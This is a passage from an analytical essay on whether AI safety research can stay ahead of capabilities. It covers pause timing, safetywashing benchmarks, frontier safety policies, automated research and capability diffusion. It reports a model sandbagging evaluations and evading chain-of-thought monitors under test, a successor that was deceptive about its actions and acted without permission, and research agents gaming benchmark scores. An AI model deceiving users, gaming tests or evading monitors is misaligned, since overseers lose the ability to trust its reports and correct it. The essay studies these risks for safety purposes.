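Here $\lambda(u)$ is the monthly hazard at date $u$ without a pause, $T$ is the end of development, and $z(u)$ is the extra knowledge from the pause that is still useful at date $u$. The integral is the later hazard that the pause removes. The last term is the hazard added by waiting. It multiplies $w(t)$, the monthly hazard from the current model when the pause begins, by $g$, the length of the pause adjusted for the fall in hazard as the laboratory learns.

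Useful knowledge depends on when the laboratory gains it:

$$z(u)=m(t)\,\delta\,e^{-d[F(u)-F(t)]}.$$

The laboratory gains $m(t)$ of knowledge in each month of the pause, and $d$ determines how quickly that knowledge loses its value as capability $F$ rises. An early pause protects more of the path, but a later one may produce more knowledge per month, and less of that knowledge loses its value before the most dangerous models arrive. Delaying the pause from one date to another is worthwhile only if the extra protection after the second date exceeds the protection lost in between, plus any increase in hazard during the pause.

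Gan calculates the best time for a twelve-month pause in the scenario where the full-speed risk is 75 per cent:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
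| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Neither rising productivity nor fading knowledge alone makes a long wait before pausing worthwhile. If only productivity rises, pausing at once is still best. If half the knowledge fades but productivity stays the same, waiting two months lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points. With both effects, waiting nine months lowers it by three points, a small gain compared with the 45 points from pausing at once.

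Progress is slow at first, so by Gan's formulas the laboratory has covered only about 18 per cent of the capability range even by month 9.2. Safety research is by then 22 per cent more productive than at the start, and about 14 per cent more of its results survive to the end. The best policy is therefore to wait for models that are somewhat better but not yet dangerous.

These calculations assume that productivity rises smoothly, but Christiano's experience suggests that some techniques hardly work on models below a certain size. Suppose a laboratory cannot benefit from a pause until it reaches the middle of the capability range, in month 15. With constant productivity and lasting knowledge, the formulas give a 51 per cent chance of a catastrophe if it pauses then, compared with 15 per cent if it had paused at the start. Pausing after month 16.7 increases the risk, because the current model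 is too dangerous and too little of the path remains for new knowledge to make much safer.

A limit on monthly hazard can also make a laboratory pause at a worse time. When productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard below a limit of 0.15 a month throughout. A laboratory that pauses earlier learns too little that will still protect its final models, and one that pauses later has already exceeded the limit. Starting at the best permitted time leaves a 32 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than pausing at once, which would exceed the limit only near the end.

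All these pauses delay later capabilities by a year, so their benefits come partly from delay. But we can still learn about order by comparing starting dates, because the pause has the same length each time and development ends on the same date.

### The safety tax

How early safety work has to start also depends on which capability levels require most of it. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term "safety tax" for the investment in safety needed at each level. Two paths could need the same total investment, but one might spread it over many levels while the other needs most of it at a single level. The second path is harder to follow safely if AI passes through that level quickly.

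Suppose a laboratory in Gan's scenario wants to develop AI at full speed and stay below the main hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month. According to the formulas, its safety knowledge has to halve the hazard about three times by the middle of the capability range and almost seven times by the end. Its usual amount of safety research would halve the hazard 1.9 times by the middle and 2.2 times by the end.

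Almost four of the required halvings fall in the last three months, but the laboratory could achieve only about one in that time, even if it devoted all its compute to safety. Money and chips can't make up for a late start, so it has to do most of the work before it needs the results.

The capability level at which the tax peaks also determines which techniques can help. If the peak is only a little above current capabilities, developers will have to rely mostly on techniques they can build now. If it is much higher, they may be able to use intermediate systems to develop debate and other methods that don't work in small models, perhaps with AI systems doing some of the research. Nobody knows where the peak is, so it would be risky to rely entirely on either kind of technique.

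Competition makes the peak more dangerous because developers save the most there by skipping the safety investment. Cheaper safety features reduce that temptation.

### Safety that comes with scale

Some safety properties may need no head start, because models improve on them as developers use more compute. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for such properties by comparing models' safety and capability scores. They combined the results of twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score is the first principal component of the results, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models, in this case about 71 per cent.

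They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tended to be less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
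|---|---|
| Conversation that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Knowing everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Treating groups of people equally (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

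Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The last figure in the table is negative almost by definition, since a model that knows more biology will know more that could be misused. The figure for sycophancy is more worrying, because more capable models more often told users what they wanted to hear.

A high correlation might mean that the safety property improves with compute. Premise 2, that the necessary ideas will be there when the compute arrives, would then be nearly true of that property. But the benchmark may instead be measuring capability. Ren and colleagues demonstrate this with calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of calibration error had only a 20 per cent correlation with accuracy on a language test. Another measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent,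 because it combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

Ren and colleagues found the same problem with two datasets that researchers use to test methods like debate. Scores on these datasets correlated 78 and 89 per cent with capability, so a laboratory that reported higher scores as progress in supervising AI might only have trained a larger model. They call this safetywashing, and recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models will still have.

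Another suggestion is to judge a technique partly by whether it makes a safety property improve with scale. Such techniques are worth looking for early, because once developers have one, every later increase in compute makes their models safer in that respect. If a technique has to be rebuilt for each model, developers have to start that work early every time.

The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, and leaves out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency and anomaly detection. Results from newer models suggest that the correlations can change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable broadly released model at the time, resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had used new training techniques, so the improvement did not come from scale alone.

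Safety can also get worse from one model to the next. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled its release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. This evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models.

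### When an early technique stops working

A safety technique can arrive in time and later lose its value. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI system can read this text for signs of trouble. For example, a monitor can catch a model cheating on a test more easily if the model has written that it intends to cheat.

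This technique was available before the most dangerous models existed, and OpenAI has said it helped researchers reduce misbehaviour. But the people who relied on it knew it might not last. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper describing it as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring had become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. The model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to avoid being caught, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

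Most of these results came from tests in which researchers told Astra to avoid detection, so they don't show that it hides its intentions in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The company's other evaluations suggest that Astra is better aligned overall than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The monitor's lower reliability may be acceptable now because Astra apparently misbehaved less, but it makes it harder to check whether a later model is as well behaved as it seems.

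New capability ideas may weaken monitoring further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the design and extend it until models reason in ways people can't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

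If their fear is right, a discovery that makes models more efficient could undo a protection developers already had. It would then matter whether a replacement for the monitor arrived before that discovery. OpenAI says its results underline the need for ways to audit alignment that don't rely on written reasoning. In Gan's terms, some safety knowledge fades as capability rises, although nobody has measured how fast.

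### Rules that put safeguards first

If safety techniques won't arrive first on their own, developers or governments can hold a capability back until the matching safety technique exists. In the toy model of ideas and compute, such a rule delays the capability by six months and removes the gap between the two.

However, such a rule can create a deadlock if developers need to study the forbidden system to learn how to control it. If the rule bans training the system, they can never develop the safeguard, so the capability never becomes available. If it bans only release, researchers can study the system in the laboratory, but the public is still exposed to anything that goes wrong there. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from models still in testing.

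Company policies have put the restriction at different stages. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. These are protocols that leading AI companies use to keep the risks from their models acceptable. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counts twelve companies that have one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

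GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that models must pass before employees can use them. These requirements apply once a model reaches the threshold, so they leave a period in which a developer may have the capability without knowing it.

OpenAI has since proposed applying the restriction earlier. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other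 safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The blogger thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

A developer can avoid part of the deadlock by learning from smaller systems first. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to study how models behave and to check its safeguards. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Moving in stages lets researchers study a strong model under tight restrictions before they give it more access.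 Both approaches work only for dangers that appear in smaller or contained systems.

A rule also needs a good way to decide whether safeguards are adequate. If it relied on a benchmark that tracks capability, a company could pass by training a larger model, and the rule would not change the order. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, since OpenAI has found that this gets harder as capability grows. The rule would then depend on a property that doesn't improve with scale.

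Capability is also hard to measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A new method of that kind could take a model past a limit without changing its perplexity, so enforcing the rule would depend on the other evaluations.

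Competition can lead companies to abandon even well-designed safety rules. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for this change, since a pause does little good if a less careful company takes the lead. But the change removes the requirement in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skip safety work.

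OpenAI has paused the training of its most capable models even though, as InfoCom reports, this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies keep developing stronger models without penalising the more careful ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI also wants Congress to mandate safety requirements based on capability. For now, much depends on what companies choose to do. OpenAI (2026) describes some of its internal safety practices as going beyond current legal requirements, so the law would not stop it from abandoning them. The proposal for capability limits also leaves open who would enforce them.

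## Which kind of AI research is automated first

A rule that holds back a capability has to last until the matching safety research is done. How long that takes increasingly depends on AI systems, which now do much of the research inside AI companies and can work on both capabilities and safety. If they speed up capability research first, dangerous capabilities may arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Speeding up safety research first improves the order of discoveries without anyone slowing down.

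### How a shortage of compute could favour safety

When one part of a job gets faster, the slow parts limit how fast the whole job gets done, an effect known as Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this has happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint as Claude models write more code.

Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up a share $s$ of a research project, and that AI makes everything else $k$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

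$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}.$$

If $k$ is 10, a capability project that spends half its time waiting for chips becomes 1.8 times as fast, while a safety project that spends a tenth of its time waiting becomes 5.3 times as fast. Even unlimited AI labour could only double the speed of the capability project. (The shares are illustrations, and how far extra labour can replace experiments is still in dispute.)

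The same formula applies to anything else that AI can't speed up. If people have to spend half of a safety project checking its results, that project also becomes only 1.8 times as fast. A compute shortage therefore favours safety research only if checking results slows it less than the shortage slows other research.

### Wehner's forecast

In January 2026, Jan Wehner published a forecast of the order in which AI will speed up different areas of AI research. In one of the two scenarios he opens with, AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030, and capabilities advance in one year about as much as they did between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research needs new concepts and has few clear signs of success, so AI doesn't greatly speed it up until 2032, when alignment research is already far behind.

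In the other scenario, AI helps with many areas of research in 2030, and researchers solve key problems in alignment theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. AI's extra labour barely changes the pace of capability research, which depends mostly on building more compute. By the time AI can accelerate capability research in 2032, the key safety problems are already solved. Wehner thinks this world would be much safer, and it is possible only because capability research is compute-bound.

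He predicted that most areas of capability research will nevertheless get a tenfold speed-up first, meaning that a field makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten years with current tools. He did not forecast dates, and he thought his conclusions would be about the same for any speed-up between twofold and thirtyfold.

To reach this prediction, Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI can speed up the area more easily. The averages below for each factor are calculated from his scores.

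| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Plenty of data on how to do the research | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Progress limited by labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk that AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
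| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

The ten areas came out as follows:

| Safety research | Score | Capability research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training and inference efficiency | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
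| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training methods | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |

Agent scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. AI control means preventing harm even if a model is trying to cause it, and scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people find hard to judge. Four of the five capability areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It scores lower than three safety areas because testing better methods takes so much compute.

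The scores are given to two decimal places but are much less precise than that. Wehner spent about a week on the project. He skimmed papers and read AI-generated reports on each area, counted papers on Google Scholar to judge how much data exists, and had a Claude model rate ten papers per area for insight. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to score every area. In the final average, his judgment counts for five-eighths and the AI ratings for the rest.

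### What happens if compute counts for more

Wehner warned that his conclusions are sensitive to the weights. Let $w$ be the weight on the compute factor, which he set at 2.5. The other six weights add up to 6.1, so the two averages are

$$\text{safety}=\frac{24.60+8.07w}{6.1+w},\qquad \text{capability}=\frac{44.32+4.45w}{6.1+w}.$$

Doubling $w$ to 5 gives averages of 5.85 for safety and 6.00 for capability, which narrows the gap from 1.24 to 0.15. The averages are equal when $w$ is about 5.4, and at 6 safety leads by 6.04 to 5.87. The forecast therefore reverses only if compute gets almost half of the total weight, compared with 29 per cent in Wehner's version.

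Someone who believes compute sets the pace of AI might well give compute that much weight. But a weighted average represents a bottleneck poorly, because it lets a good score on one factor make up for a bad score on another. A researcher who gets perfect feedback still has to wait for chips. If compute were the only limit, every safety area would come before every capability area, since the lowest safety score on that factor is 6.75 and the highest capability score is 6.62. If feedback were the only limit, every capability area would come first, since the lowest capability score is 6.00 and the highest safety score is 4.38. So the forecast depends mainly on whether chips or clear feedback will be harder to get.

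Wehner also addressed the concern that his result comes from assuming that AI will scheme against its developers. Without that factor, capability research still leads, 6.34 to 5.40.

One reader of the forecast raised a better objection. Once AI systems can do tasks that take weeks, testing whether a new version is better will take weeks too, unless researchers find a faster substitute. This will slow much of capability research, while safety researchers can still learn a lot from short tests. The reader later agreed that the underlying problem is feedback. If feedback in capability research became as poor as it is in safety research, the gap between the averages would shrink from 1.24 to 0.06, so the objection could make the forecast a toss-up.

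Wehner also did not consider how easily many AI systems can share a piece of work, or what happens when researchers switch to areas that AI has not yet taken over. Both could move the result either way. A sudden improvement in AI might also speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, in which case their order would matter little.

### Automated safety research with a clear score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how far AI can already do safety research when success is easy to measure. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and telling users what they want to hear. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open-weight model.

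Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor, another copy of the model, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip and received a score. It could see the other agents' results and keep trying for up to 48 hours.

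The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the training closed, so a model that went from 40 to 70 per cent on a benchmark had closed half of it. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. They rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

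The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck.

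In 30 further runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas and did no better than when they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised its alignment score to 65 per cent. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 per cent. Both scores cover only the ten failures.

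This study is good evidence that AI can automate some safety research with very little compute. At 30 minutes each, 150 training runs take 75 hours on a single chip. The work also has unusually clear feedback, so the result fits Wehner's forecast just as well as it fits the hope that a compute shortage will favour safety. Two of the three people who ran the study worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but they published their code and benchmarks, so others can check the main results.

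Chen and colleagues worry that harder failures will appear only when AI agents work for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. The low compute needs of safety research may therefore be temporary.

### Research without a clear score

Much safety research has no benchmark for measuring progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such work can go wrong even if the AIs doing it are not trying to sabotage it. They might produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe that contains a systematic error neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. Research that is hard to check could therefore appear to speed up greatly without producing reliable results.

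In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle questions that have no score. They gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

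The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money.

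Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems. Companies have released stronger models since, so the result may already be out of date.

The study lends some support to Wehner's distinction between engineering and insight, but it doesn't show that safety research is behind capability research. Capability research also includes open-ended questions, and agents may be equally bad at those. Kirgis and colleagues also list experiments in which agents beat experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as training models of about GPT-2's level more efficiently. Together, the two studies suggest that agents' success depends more on whether a task has a clear score than on whether it concerns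 safety or capability. Capability research has the advantage if more of it comes with such a score, as Wehner believes.

### Measurements inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's research AI does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of it in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or worked more independently.

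These figures are Anthropic's own. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions that the field has no standard method for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to rate AI's work. The 26 per cent covers all of the company's research, so it doesn't show whether AI leads a larger share of the safety work or of the capability work.

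Anthropic reports that in one week of July, safety research used about 6 per cent of its compute for all AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the compute for the AI-driven part. If the total includes the AI-driven compute, the share of compute that went to AI-driven work was about twice as high in safety research as in other research. We would expect this if AI had got further with safety research, but it could also mean that capability research includes big experiments that people still direct. One week of data from one company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Raj notes Anthropic's caution that some safety research takes a lot of time and little compute.

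The evidence about the speed of capability research is better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main finding, that the capability scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributes most of it to AI.

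This counts against Wehner's safer scenario, in which extra AI labour does little for capability research until 2032. It also weakens the premise that compute determines when capabilities arrive, although more compute for experiments could still have contributed. The Indian Express also reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up might show others how to go faster. The capability scores also come from Anthropic's own version of a public index.

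In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. If we accept both this figure and an overall speedup of about 1.9, Amdahl's law implies that AI leaves about 48 per cent of the work as slow as before, since $1/(0.48+0.52/12) \approx 1.9$. The true share is probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them and not everyone used that model throughout the year. We also can't tell from these numbers whether the slow part is human judgment or waiting for chips.

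A lead for capability research would be more dangerous if it were self-reinforcing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this requires each one-point rise on a capability index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. In September 2026 the estimated figure was about 9 per cent, though it seemed to be rising. Both numbers are rough, and the estimate came out before METR's findings.

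To find out which side is ahead, we would need to compare METR's 1.9 with a similar figure for safety research. Researchers have no such figure because overall progress in safety has no accepted score. The benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study cover only ten failures, all already well known to researchers.

### Ways to put safety research first

Wehner suggests several ways to change the order, including early access, where a company could use each new model only for safety research for the first month. The company's own safety researchers would probably have had the model that month anyway, so most of the benefit comes from keeping it away from capability research. If the new model would have made capability research $r$ times as fast as the old one, a month without it delays capabilities by $1-1/r$ months. That is two weeks if the model doubles the speed and three days if it adds 10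 per cent. Independent safety researchers, who normally wait for the public release, would get a head start.

Early access wouldn't slow rival companies, and it means relying on a model for safety research when people know least about it. It might also start too late if a company waits for a warning sign. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

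A company could also promise a fixed share of its compute to automated safety research. This matters more as AI does more of the work, because the researchers then need compute as well as their experiments. In Gan's model, a larger share of compute made safety research faster. But for problems like those in Chen and colleagues' study, compute is not the main limit. One of their agents costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000. A larger share would help little until researchers have more problems that agents can work on reliably, or begin studying failures that take days to appear.

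Wehner's scores suggest that clearer measures of success would help most. If feedback in safety research became as good as in capability research, the safety average would rise from 5.21 to 6.39, almost level with capability. Researchers can improve feedback by building benchmarks, or by training a known fault into models so that others can test whether a method finds it. Wehner also recommends writing detailed research proposals for AI to carry out, but the evidence for that is weaker. Human ideas did not improve the agents' results in Chen and colleagues' study, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiments failed after choosing sensible directions.

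All these measures could also speed up capability research. A company might spend its reserved compute on dual-use work, such as making models less prone to errors. Someone could run Chen and colleagues' software on capability benchmarks instead of safety ones. That would probably add little danger, because capability researchers already have clear scores and automated ways to improve them, which safety researchers mostly lack. Wehner expects some spillover but thinks tools built for automated safety research would help safety much more than capability.

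The greater danger with clearer measures is that they might be wrong. In Chen and colleagues' study, methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not work more generally, and 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which was easy to catch. A more capable agent might exploit an error that the benchmark's developers had missed. If a company lifted a restriction because of the resulting score, it would release the capability before it had a safety technique that worked.

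## Who gets an idea or a capability first

The premise that risk depends only on which levels AI reaches, and when, concerns the best AI system in the world and leaves out how many people can use a system that good. Bostrom's 2002 argument about nanotechnology was about how many had access. He wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack, rather than before anyone had it. In the passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom explains that once many parties share a secret or a technology, stopping it from spreading further becomes extremely hard.

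The arithmetic is that of the unilateralist's curse. If each actor with a certain capability has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 3 per cent with three actors and 63 per cent with a hundred, even if the best system is the same and arrived on the same date. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

Nielsen accepts Bostrom's point but adds that a monopoly can sometimes slow the spread of a technology. The Dutch company ASML is almost the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up with ASML. An idea for training an AI model more cheaply is much easier to copy than those machines, so others may soon have it too.

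### How cheaper training spreads a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a given sum of money buys a better model each year because chips and methods improve. The cost of training a program to recognise 93 per cent of the pictures in a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

When it becomes cheaper to train a model of a given quality, more actors can afford one (the access effect). Every actor, including the one with the most to spend, can also train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Large investors in compute therefore tend to reach a new capability first. Companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and individuals and academic groups later still, but by then the large investors usually have better models.

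A worked example shows how much one idea can change the access effect. Suppose a leader has just reached a capability, and a follower has a tenth of the compute it needs. The follower's compute doubles every year, while better methods cut the requirement threefold every year. The follower therefore closes the gap by a factor of six a year and reaches the capability after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6}\approx 1.29\ \text{years},$$

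or about 15 months. Now suppose someone publishes an idea that immediately cuts the requirement by another factor of three. The follower then needs only 3.3 times its current compute, and gets there in $\ln(10/3)/\ln 6$ years, or about 8 months. The leader's date doesn't change, because it has already passed. (All the figures are illustrations.)

If defenders need a year to prepare for the capability, they are ready three months before the follower has it if the idea stays private, but four months after if someone publishes the idea. Publication therefore changes whether the defence or the follower's capability comes first, even though the frontier has not moved.

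Restricting chips has the opposite effect, but works more slowly. If the follower's compute grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, the follower would need about 18 months to catch up. That adds three months to the leader's lead, less than half the time the leader loses by publishing the idea.

The published idea may also help the leader. If the leader did not already know the idea and its compute grows fivefold a year, it reaches its next capability about five months sooner. If the leader was already using the idea, publication helps only the others. An idea whose benefit grows with compute, as the Transformer's did, favours the leader because it saves more compute on the next capability than on the last one.

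Pilz and colleagues think the leader's advantage can be a defence. A company with a stronger model could use it to detect attacks by people with weaker ones, or could run many more copies than they can. But this fails if the capability favours the attacker. For example, they doubt that a very good protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly worse one. The advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful in practice. Followers can then match the leader's performance, and the leader's only remaining advantage is having more chips.

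For simplicity, the main model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant and that everyone has the same methods. In practice, large investors have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret, so the real gaps between actors may be wider than in the model. Some dangerous capabilities also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, which came out the same year. When a capability needs so little compute, access to chips doesn't limit who can develop it, and it can spread as fast as the idea behind it.

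The biggest exception to the model occurs when a developer publishes an AI system's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the system instead of training their own. Followers can get the capability on the day of the release, so recent measurements of how fast capabilities spread mostly concern open-weight models.

### How far behind the followers are

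In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. They compared models on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

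The "not significantly better" standard is generous, because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Edwards and Emberson also give two reasons the true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture.

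Measurements of hacking ability are the most relevant to who can do harm. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the first estimate of this gap by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and two kinds of test.

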